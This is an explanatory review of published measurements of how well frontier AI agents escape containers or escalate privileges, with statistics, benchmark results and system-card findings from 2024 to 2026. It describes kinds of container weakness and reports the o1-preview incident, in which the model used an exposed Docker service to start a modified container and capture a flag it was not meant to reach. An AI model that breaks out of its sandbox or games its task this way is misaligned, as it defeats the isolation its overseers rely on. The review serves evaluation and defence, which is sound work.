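# How often frontier AI models escape containers: published results from 2024 to 2026

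## What a container escape is and how success is measured

A container is an isolated environment for running programs. It shares the operating-system kernel of the computer it runs on, called the host. A container escape happens when a program inside the container reads or acts on the host in a way the container should prevent. Security engineers have long treated escapes as a problem of human attackers and malicious software. Escapes are now also a concern with language models, because many of them work as agents that issue commands, read the output and decide what to do next, and those commands usually run inside a container. Researchers have measured how often frontier models, the most capable of their time, can escape. They first tested related skills, and SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark for container escape, appeared in March 2026.

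### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls access to files, the network and devices. Other programs request these resources through system calls. A container relies on the kernel to separate one group of programs from the rest. *How containers work*, from the developer documentation of the SKAO radio observatory, describes the two main Linux features involved. Namespaces give a container its own processes, network connections and table of file systems, so a program inside does not see the other programs on the machine. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and network traffic the container may use.

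A container's files come from an image, a package with everything needed to run the container. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) advises developers to include only the application's own programs and libraries in the image, since the host's kernel supplies the rest of the operating system's functions. An agent often has administrator (root) rights inside its container, but these normally give it much less power than root rights on the host, because Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate capabilities and a container receives only some of them. An operator can also block system calls the program doesn't need.

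A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run by software called a hypervisor. A program that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the physical computer, whereas a program that takes over the kernel beneath a container controls the host. *MID-015*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats and defences by the American non-profit MITRE, gives a second reason for calling containers the weaker barrier: a kernel typically has a larger attack surface (more code open to attack) than a hypervisor. An operator can combine the two by running containers inside a virtual machine. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this arrangement, with a hypervisor as the bare minimum and a container inside it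 to remove unnecessary privileges.

Agents still run in containers, mainly because containers are convenient and use fewer resources, since they need no second operating system. *Security Assurance for Linux Containers*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists short development cycles, efficient use of resources and tools for automation among their advantages. An image built on one machine runs unmodified on another, and operators replace used containers with fresh copies instead of repairing them, which helps when testing an agent requires hundreds of identical environments. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest providers typically use small virtual machines or put a substitute kernel between the program and the host. Much open-source agent software, and many tools on developers' own computers, instead use standard containers made with Docker, a widely used container program,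 for speed and compatibility.

Testers use the broader term "sandbox" for any environment that limits what an agent can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs its evaluations in sandboxes so that staff can observe a model's behavior without real-world harm (AISI, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*). Unlike an ordinary intruder, who must first find a way to run code on someone else's machine, an agent gets that ability from its operator to do its job, so the container may be the first obstacle it meets.

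### Escape, privilege escalation and compliance

MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) covers breaking out of a container or virtual machine to reach the underlying host. From there, an attacker may move to other containers on the same machine or install something that survives a restart. Marchand and colleagues don't measure escapes from virtual machines, which are a separate and usually harder problem.

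Privilege escalation means moving from an ordinary account to one with more rights. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* gives root and local administrator accounts as examples of the result. It does not require a container, since a user can become root on a plain Linux server. It can also happen entirely inside a container, where a program becomes root but stays confined. A program that is already root in its container can escape without escalating first if it can write to a folder of the host's system files. Some attacks involve both, using a kernel flaw to gain higher rights and then to leave the container. The skills overlap, but a success rate for privilege escalation does not measure how often a model escapes containers.

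Both differ from a model's willingness to comply with a harmful request, which researchers often test with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the model's training to refuse. A test of escape is supposed to measure skill. Marchand and colleagues told each agent that it worked for an ethical security company and had permission to do whatever the challenge required, so a model that escaped was not disobeying anyone. Refusals still affect the score, because a model that declines to try fails the task just like one that lacks the skill. The researchers therefore counted refusals separately by searching the transcripts for typical refusal wording. They also found that models often carried on after refusing and sometimes completed the task.

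### Three kinds of weakness

Every container escape exploits a weakness, and the easiest to exploit is usually a misconfiguration, a setting that weakens isolation even though the software itself has no flaw. For example, someone may start a container in "privileged" mode, which removes most of its restrictions, or give it access to the interface that controls all containers on the machine. Developers do this for convenience, and AISI notes that such settings easily arise in developer tools and quickly built agent prototypes. The attacker has to notice the setting and know what it permits. Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional experienced in container escapes would need less than ten minutes for the simplest cases.

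A known vulnerability is a publicly documented software flaw, usually with a patch. Attackers can still use it wherever the operator has not installed the patch. To do so, the attacker must work out which version of the software is running, recall or find a matching flaw, and often adapt and compile a published demonstration exploit for the target machine. Estimates of how long such tasks take range from about thirty minutes to two hours.

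The hardest kind is the zero-day, a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about. The attacker has no description to recall or demonstration to adapt, so it has to find the flaw before exploiting it.

The first two kinds overlap in difficulty. Among the tasks of Marchand and colleagues, one that relies on a single excessive permission is estimated to take one to two hours, while one that relies on a documented flaw is estimated to take about thirty minutes. The researchers deliberately excluded zero-days because undiscovered flaws are an open-ended and shifting target, whereas a fixed set of known weaknesses allows a controlled comparison between models. A high score therefore shows that a model can find and use a weakness the testers put there, but not how likely it is to escape a container with careful settings and current patches, where only a zero-day would help.

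Operators can remove misconfigurations by setting up containers carefully, and known vulnerabilities by installing updates promptly. Against a zero-day, they can only add barriers, such as a virtual machine around the container, or watch for suspicious activity.

### Three layers

Weaknesses occur at several layers of the software that runs containers. A survey by Jarkas and colleagues (2025) catalogues more than 200 of them, and Marchand and colleagues adopt its scheme. The tests cover three layers and exclude the application inside the container and the physical hardware.

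Orchestration is the highest of the three. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, an orchestrator manages many containers across many machines by fetching images, deciding which host runs each container, and restarting containers elsewhere if a host fails. Kubernetes is the best-known example. Because an orchestrator can create containers with any permissions, a program that gains influence over the orchestrator may not need to attack its own container.

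The runtime, such as Docker, is the software that starts each container and sets up its isolation. It has high privileges on the host, so an error in it or a careless instruction to it can give a program inside the container access to the host.

The kernel is the lowest layer, and it enforces the isolation. Many kernel flaws have nothing to do with containers themselves, but they matter here because a program in a container makes its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the host, as MITRE's *TID-207* points out.

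Kind and layer are independent of each other, and the tasks of Marchand and colleagues include both misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities at each layer:

| Layer | Example of a misconfiguration | Example of a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | An account with the right to create new containers | A flaw in a tool that copies files out of containers |
| Runtime | Access to Docker's control interface from inside the container | A flaw that exposes the host's file system to the container |
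| Kernel | A container that shares the host's list of processes | A timing error in the kernel's handling of memory |

### Counting successes

Most tests of this kind use capture-the-flag scoring. The tester places a secret string, the flag, where only someone who has solved the security problem can read it. In a container escape test, the flag is in a file on the host. The agent submits a string, and a program compares it with the flag. A match counts as a success and anything else as a failure, so no judge has to assess the attempt, and a model gains nothing by wrongly claiming success. The measure is coarse, because an agent that completes nine steps out of ten scores the same as one that never started. A match also doesn't prove that the agent used the intended weakness, so Marchand and colleagues read the records of successful attempts to look for unintended routes.

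Models vary from one attempt to the next, so testers let each model try each task several times. One attempt by one model at one task is a run. Two summaries of the results are common:

- The mean success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the number of all runs.
- "Solved at least once" is the number of tasks with one or more successful runs, divided by the number of tasks.

A model's mean success rate can be far lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. Suppose a model makes five runs at each of ten tasks and succeeds in exactly one run per task. Its mean success rate is 20% (10 of 50 runs), but it has solved 100% of the tasks at least once. A second model that succeeds in all five runs at two tasks and in none at the other eight also has a mean of 20%, but it has solved only 20% of the tasks. The mean alone does not show that the first model can solve more tasks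 but does so less reliably.

The "solved at least once" rate also rises with the number of runs. If a model has a 20% chance of success in each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once is 67% in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% in ten. Rates from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable without adjustment. The mean depends on the mix of tasks, so the same models score higher on a benchmark with a larger share of easy tasks.

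The mean success rate is closer to the risk an operator faces when a failed attempt would raise an alarm or break the container. But if an agent can try again unnoticed, one success in five runs may be enough. Marchand and colleagues put the cost of many of their runs at around one dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap.

### What five runs can establish

With only five runs per task, the observed share of successes can be far from the model's true success rate. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method breaks down when every run fails or every run succeeds. After no successes in five runs, it gives a range of 0 to 0%, even though five failures don't prove that the model can't do the task. Marchand and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which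 avoids this problem.

The observed share of successes in n runs varies around the true rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 such standard errors of the observed share. When no run succeeds, this condition becomes p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. The interval is therefore 0 to 43% for 0 of 5 and 0 to 28% for 0 of 10. When every run succeeds, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), so the interval for 5 of 5 is 57 to 100%.

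A zero in a table of results is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot escape. A model that escapes in two runs out of five on average can easily fail five times in a row (the chance is about 8%). A tester would need 73 runs without a success to bring the upper limit of the interval below 5%. Five runs can separate a result of 0 of 5 from 5 of 5, because the intervals do not overlap, but results in between leave a wide range of possible rates, such as 4 to 62% for 1 of 5.

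Pooling several tasks makes the interval narrower, but the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, five runs of each give a pooled result of 5 of 10, with an interval of 24 to 76%, although neither task's success rate is in that range. An interval for a difficulty level is best read as a rough guide to the precision of the average over those particular tasks.

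### Told to escape, or escaping unasked

The success rate in these tests measures how often a model escapes when told to, not how often it would break out in ordinary use. Marchand and colleagues tell the agent that it is inside a container and that its goal is to reach the host, and leave it to find the weakness itself. In a second version they also name the weakness, to measure the skill of exploiting it separately from the skill of finding it. AISI likewise states in its summary of the results that the models escape when prompted to do so.

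Whether a model tries to escape without being asked is a question about its behaviour. An agent might break out because it needs access to the host to reach its assigned goal, or because text it reads while working contains hostile instructions (indirect prompt injection). The risk in use depends on how often such situations arise, how the model responds, whether there is a weakness it can exploit, and whether anyone is watching.

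A model cannot escape unprompted if it is unable to escape at all, so its ability sets an upper limit on unprompted escapes. Its test score is a less certain limit, because the model may refuse or give up during the test and score below its ability. Measuring unprompted escapes would require giving agents ordinary work in containers with a known weakness, without mentioning escape. Reports of single incidents show that unprompted escapes are possible, but calculating a rate also requires a count of comparable runs in which the agent stayed inside.

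## 2024: an unplanned breach during a test, and early privilege-escalation scores

The earliest recorded case of a frontier model getting around container isolation happened by accident while OpenAI was testing o1-preview, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI described it in the model's system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. The incident could not provide a success rate, but researchers in Vienna were meanwhile measuring success rates for a related skill, privilege escalation on ordinary Linux machines.

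### The o1-preview incident

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, dated 12 September 2024, describes a capture-the-flag challenge in which the model had to connect to a separate Linux container over a network, then find and exploit a flaw in its software to read the flag. In one run, a bug in OpenAI's test system stopped the container from starting. The model scanned the network for the container and instead found the host's Docker control service, which a misconfiguration had left open to the network. It tried to find out why the container had failed. When it could not repair the fault, it used the service to start a modified copy of the container and got the flag from the copy's output.

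The model acted on the host by sending commands to the Docker service. This was a container escape if the agent's own commands ran inside a container. OpenAI implies that they did by referring to a "container network", but does not say so explicitly. Marchand and colleagues later included a similar misconfiguration in SandboxEscapeBench and gave it the lowest of their five difficulty ratings.

Anyone who controls the Docker service can usually do much more than the model did, such as create containers that can read the host's files. According to OpenAI, the model read only the flag, which came from the challenge container. The host was itself a virtual machine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* quotes a social-media post claiming that the model "broke out of its host VM", but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did. OpenAI also says that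 its test system did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security, and that the system remained secure despite the misconfiguration.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also classed the run as reward hacking, which means reaching the scored result by a route the task's designers did not intend, and saw in it elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. Here the model had an impossible task, gained access to the Docker host, and used that access to finish the task anyway.

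Nobody had told the OpenAI model to break into the host, so the run differs from a test in which escape is the assigned goal. But the model was already working on an offensive security exercise, where scanning a network and exploiting any weaknesses found is normal. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do in a container while fixing a spreadsheet or a web page. The model was also a research version without the additional safety training that OpenAI gives to the models it releases.

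### Why the incident gives no rate

No rate can be calculated from the incident, because OpenAI does not report how many runs were comparable, meaning runs in which the target was down and the Docker service was exposed. OpenAI tested its models on more than a hundred challenges with 12 attempts at each, which makes over 1,200 runs per model. It had selected challenges with working environments, so in most runs the model presumably had a working target and no reason to look for another way in. Dividing one incident by 1,200 runs, which gives less than 0.1%, would therefore mean very little. If only one run was comparable, the observed result is 1 of 1, with a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 100%.

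OpenAI also presented the run as one noteworthy example of reward hacking, not as the result of a complete count, so other runs may or may not have contained something similar.

In the system card for the full o1 model, dated 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not observed with o1 the reward hacking it had seen with o1-preview on cybersecurity tasks. This could mean that o1 was less prone to reward hacking, or equally that OpenAI had repaired the broken challenge or closed off the Docker service, so o1 never had the same opportunity.

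The models' scores on these tests were modest. In September the final version of o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school challenges at least once in 12 runs, none of the university-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI noted that most of the solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, so the incident was an extreme case of something the models did regularly. In December, after changing its test method, OpenAI reported scores of 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview on the same three levels, and 46%, 13% and 13% for o1. It rated the cybersecurity risk of both models as low. The rise from 0 to 25% in o1-preview's university-level score shows how much the scores depend on the method, and they are now only of historical interest. They did not measure container escape, so they could not have predicted whether a model would use an open Docker service when it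 found one.

### The joint government tests of o1

Two government bodies, AISI (then called the UK AI Safety Institute) and the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, tested o1 before its release. Their agents worked inside Docker containers, but the tests did not involve escaping those containers. The task closest to a container escape was one of AISI's, which required the agent to break out of a "chroot jail", an old Unix mechanism that confines a program to one part of the file system. A chroot jail isolates a program far less than a modern container does and is usually easier to break out of.

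US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list this task as an example from a suite of 47 challenges. Experts rated both the exploitation skill and the operating-system knowledge it requires at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. The institutes give no separate result for the task. The closest figure is for the three apprentice-level tasks in the operating-system category, on which o1 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 60%. Three equally weighted tasks cannot produce 60%, so the score must involve some weighting, and readers cannot tell from it whether any of the models got out of the jail.

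The wider results measure general hacking skill. Of the tasks for technically skilled people without security training, o1 solved 79% at least once in ten runs. For apprentice-level tasks, the report gives o1's score as 46% in its summary and 36% in its results section, and the difference is unexplained. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institutes had examined a month earlier in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, scored 90% on the first level and 46% on the apprentice level.

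The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Its categories include cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs, but not container escape or privilege escalation. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, and its mean success rate was 35%. The institutes warned that the early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so a better-adapted version might have scored higher. AISI continued to track such skills in 2025, but escapes were not measured directly until SandboxEscapeBench.

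### Twelve Linux machines with one weakness each

Privilege escalation had its own benchmark well before then. In 2023, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien connected GPT-3.5 to a vulnerable Linux machine, and the model occasionally became root. The machine had several weaknesses, which made it hard to tell what the model could do. Happe, Kaplan and Cito therefore built twelve virtual machines for *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), each with only one weakness. They revised the study until October 2025, and its final version covers models from 2023 and 2024.

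The agent starts each test with an ordinary account and has to become root. All twelve weaknesses are misconfigurations:

- Three machines let the user run certain programs with root's rights.
- One lets the user give orders to Docker.
- Six expose root's access in some way, for example through a weak password or one left in a file.
- Two run scheduled jobs as root that the user can influence.

The researchers left out kernel flaws because kernel attacks often make a machine unstable and existing tools already cover them. The scores therefore don't measure whether models can exploit the kernel weaknesses that can break container isolation. The Docker machine is the most relevant to containers, although its attack is the reverse of an escape. A user already on the host creates a container to reach files that only root should access. The attack relies on the same control over Docker that o1-preview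 gained by accident. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, solved this machine in every setup the researchers tried.

A program called hackingBuddyGPT connected the models to the machines. It showed the model what had happened so far, asked for the next command, ran it and returned the output. A run normally ended when the model became root or had used 60 rounds. The researchers varied the model's memory, showing it either the raw history of commands and outputs, cut to about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), or a short list of facts that it rewrote after every command. In some runs they also gave the model a one-sentence hint, usually naming the type of weakness, such as a possible password somewhere in the file system.

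For comparison, a professional tester with seven years of experience attempted the same machines, with about five minutes for each, then used the hints to retry the ones left unsolved. The table gives the number of machines solved out of twelve, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Tester or model | Memory | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | – | 9 (75%) | 11 (92%) |
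| GPT-4-Turbo | List of facts | 8 (67%) | 10 (83%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Raw history | 4 (33%) | 8 (67%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Raw history | 2 (17%) | 6 (50%) |
| Llama3 70B | Raw history | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |
| Llama3 8B | Raw history | 0 (0%) | 2 (17%) |

Of two conventional programs for automatic privilege escalation, one solved two machines and the other solved one. No model or human solved the harder of the two machines with scheduled jobs, where the attacker has to prepare something and then wait for the system to run it.

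Happe and colleagues describe GPT-4-Turbo as comparable to a human professional, but the evidence is thin because they compared it with only one person, who worked for about an hour. That person also solved one machine partly by recognising a password from an earlier one. The results list only one outcome per machine and setup, so the success rates are uncertain. GPT-4-Turbo solved 4 of 12 machines without the list of facts (95% Wilson interval 14 to 61%) and 8 of 12 with it (39 to 86%). The evidence that the list helped is stronger than these overlapping ranges suggest, because the eight machines included the four that GPT-4-Turbo had solved without it.

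### Finding the weakness was the hard part

GPT-4-Turbo's score ranged from 4 to 10 machines without any change to the model. Part of this variation came from the list of facts, where the model noted possible attacks as well as observations and so ended up planning its next steps. Weaker models did not benefit. GPT-3.5-Turbo still solved two machines, and Llama3 70B fell from four to one when it had both the list and the hints. GPT-4-Turbo also did better with more room for the raw history, solving eight machines without hints when the limits were 128,000 tokens and 120 rounds. When the researchers added a long extract from a public hacking guide, the model solved only five, and they concluded that it already knew the material.

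Hints helped by narrowing the search, though not in every case. Using the list of facts, GPT-4-Turbo needed 54 rounds to find and use a password left in a file, but only 3 with a hint. For a password in the command history, the number fell from 18 to 2. On the Docker machine, GPT-4-Turbo took 15 rounds with a hint, up from 3 without one.

Another experiment separated finding a flaw from exploiting it more cleanly. The researchers ran a conventional scanning program on each machine and had a model turn its output into three suggestions. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved three machines when it wrote the suggestions itself and five when GPT-4-Turbo wrote them. GPT-4-Turbo also solved five when it did both jobs. The cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo could carry out an attack about as well as GPT-4-Turbo, but was worse at picking a promising one. Happe and colleagues cite a larger gap from Fang and colleagues (2024),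 where GPT-4 exploited known vulnerabilities in 87% of cases with detailed information about the flaw and in 7% without it.

An agent in a container usually gets no hints about the container's weaknesses, so the score without hints is also the more relevant one for container escape.

### Small models in 2026

Models small enough to run on a user's own hardware did worst in the study, and Happe and colleagues concluded that such models were not yet capable of this work. Two papers from 2026 have made that conclusion outdated.

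Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, identified six recurring kinds of failure in records of failed attempts and matched each with a known remedy. They added five techniques to hackingBuddyGPT, including shortening the history, looking up reference material, and having the model reflect on its progress. Two small models, Llama3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, rose from 8% to 67% with guidance, matching the guided score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The larger Llama3.1 70B reached 83%, the same as GPT-4-Turbo with hints.

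All of these models came out in 2024, so newer training does not explain the gain. The 67% includes guidance, so the appropriate comparison is with Llama3 8B's guided result in the earlier study, 2 of 12. The difference is still large, and it means the first study badly underestimated what models of this size could do. When Probst and colleagues tested the techniques in every combination, those based on reflection contributed most. The main obstacle was again finding the weakness rather than exploiting it.

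The other paper, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), describes changing the model instead of the software around it. The researchers further trained a model with only four billion parameters, using reinforcement learning in which a program checks each attempt. Privilege escalation suits this method because a program can easily check whether the agent became root. The researchers evaluated the trained model on a twelve-scenario benchmark from the earlier work.

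The researchers also explain why a score from such a model should be interpreted with care. Ten of the twelve scenarios belong to families of weakness that the model had practised during training. They withheld only the Docker family entirely, so it is the only test of how the model handles an unfamiliar family. The tests included no secure machines, so they don't show how often the model would report a weakness that isn't there, or whether it would stop at the right point. The researchers also decline to compare their agent directly with the human tester in the original study, who used different tools and had a different time limit.

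Happe and colleagues wrote the benchmark's twelve test cases from scratch so that no model could have seen the solutions. Memorization was therefore not a concern when they first tested GPT-4-Turbo, but they then published the machines, their software and the records of the attempts. Any model trained since may have seen this material, so a high score today could reflect memory as well as skill.

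## 2025: related skills are measured, escape itself is not

In 2025, government testers, security companies and AI developers published many scores for the hacking skills of frontier models, but none of the main publications contains a rate of container escape. Marchand and colleagues reviewed earlier tests when they built SandboxEscapeBench and found that these concentrated on web applications, analyzing compiled programs and general capture-the-flag challenges. The 2025 scores measure skills that an escape requires or things a model might do after one, and some come much closer to measuring escape than others.

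### Apprentice and expert tasks

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has the broadest set of results, drawn from two years of tests on more than 30 models. The institute sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need to solve them. On apprentice-level tasks, the average success rate of the best models rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. The report's summary defines apprentices as having less than one year of experience, but its glossary keeps the earlier range of one to three years, so the level roughly means early-career work.

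In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. UK AISI doesn't name the model or say how many such tasks it completed.

The cyber tasks include finding and exploiting flaws in code, which an escape often requires. But an escape also takes knowledge of how containers work, and an apprentice-level score does not show whether a model has it. The institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved leaving a container. Its suite did contain a related task in 2024, the chroot jail in the joint test of o1. Even if the suite had included several real escapes, readers could not calculate the success rate on them from an average over all tasks.

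Models did worse in the institute's cyber range, a simulated network where an attacker must complete many steps to collect a series of flags. Over time, they captured the easiest of the first three flags more often, but they rarely captured the other two. These results are weak evidence about escapes, because breaking out of a badly configured container can take only a few steps.

### How the institute calculated its scores

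Each model usually did ten runs of each task. The institute calculated the success rate for each task and averaged these rates across tasks. It measured uncertainty with the standard error s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and n is the number of tasks. Marchand and colleagues instead pool the runs and treat each as a separate observation.

The two methods can give very different ranges for the same results. Suppose a model always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, with ten runs at each. Its mean success rate is 50%, with a standard error across tasks of about 17 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 17 to 83%. Pooling the 100 runs gives a Wilson interval of 40 to 60%. The wider range is the better guide to how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind, because it allows for the chance that ten other tasks would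 give a different average.

The institute's charts show the best score any model had reached by each date. They are useful for tracking what the strongest model can do, but they leave out weaker models' results, and a lucky score stays on the chart until another model beats it. The institute dates each model by its first release but tested later versions of some models from before 2025, so the charts may understate how fast performance improved.

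UK AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast, because success in controlled tests may not carry over to real conditions. It also says it may be underestimating what models can do. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the institute's best software, an agent reached a success rate of 25% using about 13% of the tokens it needed with unoptimised software. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A low score from 2025 may therefore reflect a small token budget as well as a lack of skill.

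### Self-replication

Self-replication means that a model copies itself to another computer and keeps running there. UK AISI tests the necessary skills using RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 tasks that it published in 2025. UK AISI's trend line uses 11 of the tasks, which cover four areas: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a computer, and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

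None of the four areas is container escape. The institute's examples are passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. An agent with internet access could do both without leaving its container. An escape could help a model reach weights or computers it is not supposed to access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, treats breaking into computing infrastructure as a prerequisite for autonomous replication in work that Marchand and colleagues cite. But a model could be good at renting servers and poor at attacking a kernel, or the reverse.

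The 60% is also an average of uneven results. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. UK AISI does not identify the models or break the average down by task. The tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and a model would have to complete several of them in sequence, undetected, to actually replicate. UK AISI found no evidence that models spontaneously try to replicate.

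### Cybench from 10% to 82%

Cybench has the longest published history of these benchmarks. It is the public set of 40 hacking tasks that the American institute used to test o1. The tasks come from four competitions, and the Cybench website describes them as professional-level. An "unguided" score counts the tasks that a model solves without having them broken down into smaller steps.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that unguided scores on the Cybench benchmark rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Cybench came out in August 2024, so the 10% must come from a test run some time after the model's release. That score matches the result for Claude 3 Opus in *Cybench* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and the 82% matches the result Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. These two models came out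 a little over 20 months apart.

| Model | Cybench score | What the score counts | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | Unguided, 40 tasks | Stanford CRFM |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Unguided, 40 tasks | Stanford CRFM |
| o1 | 35% | Mean success rate over ten runs, 40 tasks | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56% | Solved at least once in 30 runs, 39 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | Mean success rate, 39 tasks | Anthropic |
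| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | Mean success rate, 39 tasks | Anthropic |

The rise is too large to be explained by differences in method, but the size of each step is uncertain. Claude Opus 4's 56% (22 of 39 tasks) counts any task that the model solved at least once in 30 runs, so its mean success rate was probably lower, and the improvement to Claude Opus 4.5 was probably larger than the table shows. The tracking site TakeoverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, while Anthropic gives 60%. According to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber chapter in a later Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on a selection of 35 tasks, which differs by seven points from its other published score.

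Irregular describes the scores as fairly flat through late 2024, with most models below 25%, and says the turning point came in the second half of 2025. However, the government testers measured a score of 35% for o1 in December 2024, which suggests the change was less sudden.

Models may also have memorised solutions to these public challenges, and some older scores in the chart that Irregular reproduces were corrected downward for this reason. Irregular therefore also uses tasks whose designs it keeps private. On the hardest of these, the average success rate of the leading models stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Memorisation is less likely to explain this rise, but nobody outside the company can check the tasks. Irregular says that better training data, software and tools contributed to the rise, along with better reasoning.

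Cybench is now saturated. Two models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, scored 100% (*Section 3*). The rise in scores shows that general hacking skill grew quickly, but it doesn't show how often a model that scores 82% would escape a container.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 come closer in one respect, because they use flaws in real software. Marchand and colleagues cite CVE-Bench, on which agents exploited 13% of web vulnerabilities when the flaws were treated as publicly known and 10% when they were treated as unknown. They also cite CyberGym, which covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Agents succeeded there in 20% of single attempts and discovered 34 zero-days. These scores are far below the 87% that Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 for GPT-4 with detailed descriptions of known flaws. Because results vary this much among tests of the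 same general skill, none of these figures can be used to estimate how often agents would exploit the flaws that break container isolation.

### No escape rate in the 2025 system cards

Developers report their tests of dangerous capabilities in system cards, so a separate escape rate would most likely have appeared there. Anthropic gives none in its cyber results for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) or Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and OpenAI gives none in its cyber results for GPT-5 (August 2025). The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card (December 2025) has headings for capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench and a cyber range, but not for container escape.

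The key results in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) include no escape rate either. Google notes in the report that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks. This threshold is meant to warn Google before a model reaches the capability level at which it sees a heightened risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's closest test to a container escape is a set of nine challenges where the model attacks insecure software on a remote server to gain higher privileges or run its own code. Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 runs succeeds. Claude Opus 4 solved four of the five easy challenges, one of the two medium ones and neither of the hard ones. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 solved three, all of them easy. As in an escape, a successful attacker ends with more access than it started with. But the attacker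 in these challenges starts outside the target, whereas an agent in a container already runs commands on the machine it would take over.

OpenAI tested privilege escalation directly, in a scenario where the agent has to find a misconfiguration and gain higher rights in a small network. Each model made 30 runs without hints:

- gpt-5-thinking, the larger of the two reasoning models that OpenAI tested from the GPT-5 family, never succeeded (95% Wilson interval 0 to 11%).
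- ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, succeeded once (1 to 17%).
- gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model, succeeded twice (2 to 21%).

The intervals overlap, so these runs alone don't show that the smaller model was better. The runs with hints are stronger evidence. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the scenario consistently, while gpt-5-thinking solved it only infrequently. OpenAI thinks this is probably because gpt-5-thinking typically stopped working on it sooner.

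GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, had gained root access on 8 of the 12 machines built in Vienna, each of which had a single weakness. OpenAI's scenario required the agent to explore a network and combine several steps. Privilege escalation rates therefore depend heavily on how the tester builds the task, and neither result is strong evidence about escapes from a container with one exposed setting.

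In another of OpenAI's scenarios, the agent has to establish a control channel to an isolated virtual machine. This requires getting past network rules, not breaking out of a container into its host. Neither GPT-5 model solved the scenario without hints.

OpenAI's card also includes results from an outside company, Pattern Labs, which is now called Irregular, according to its *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*. gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of the company's 18 easy challenges, 8 of its 14 medium ones and none of its 4 hard ones. The model's average success rate in the "evasion" category was 51%, but this means avoiding detection by security systems, not leaving a container. The zero on hard challenges is consistent with the company's later account of near-zero scores until mid-2025, but does not independently confirm it, because both come from the same testers.

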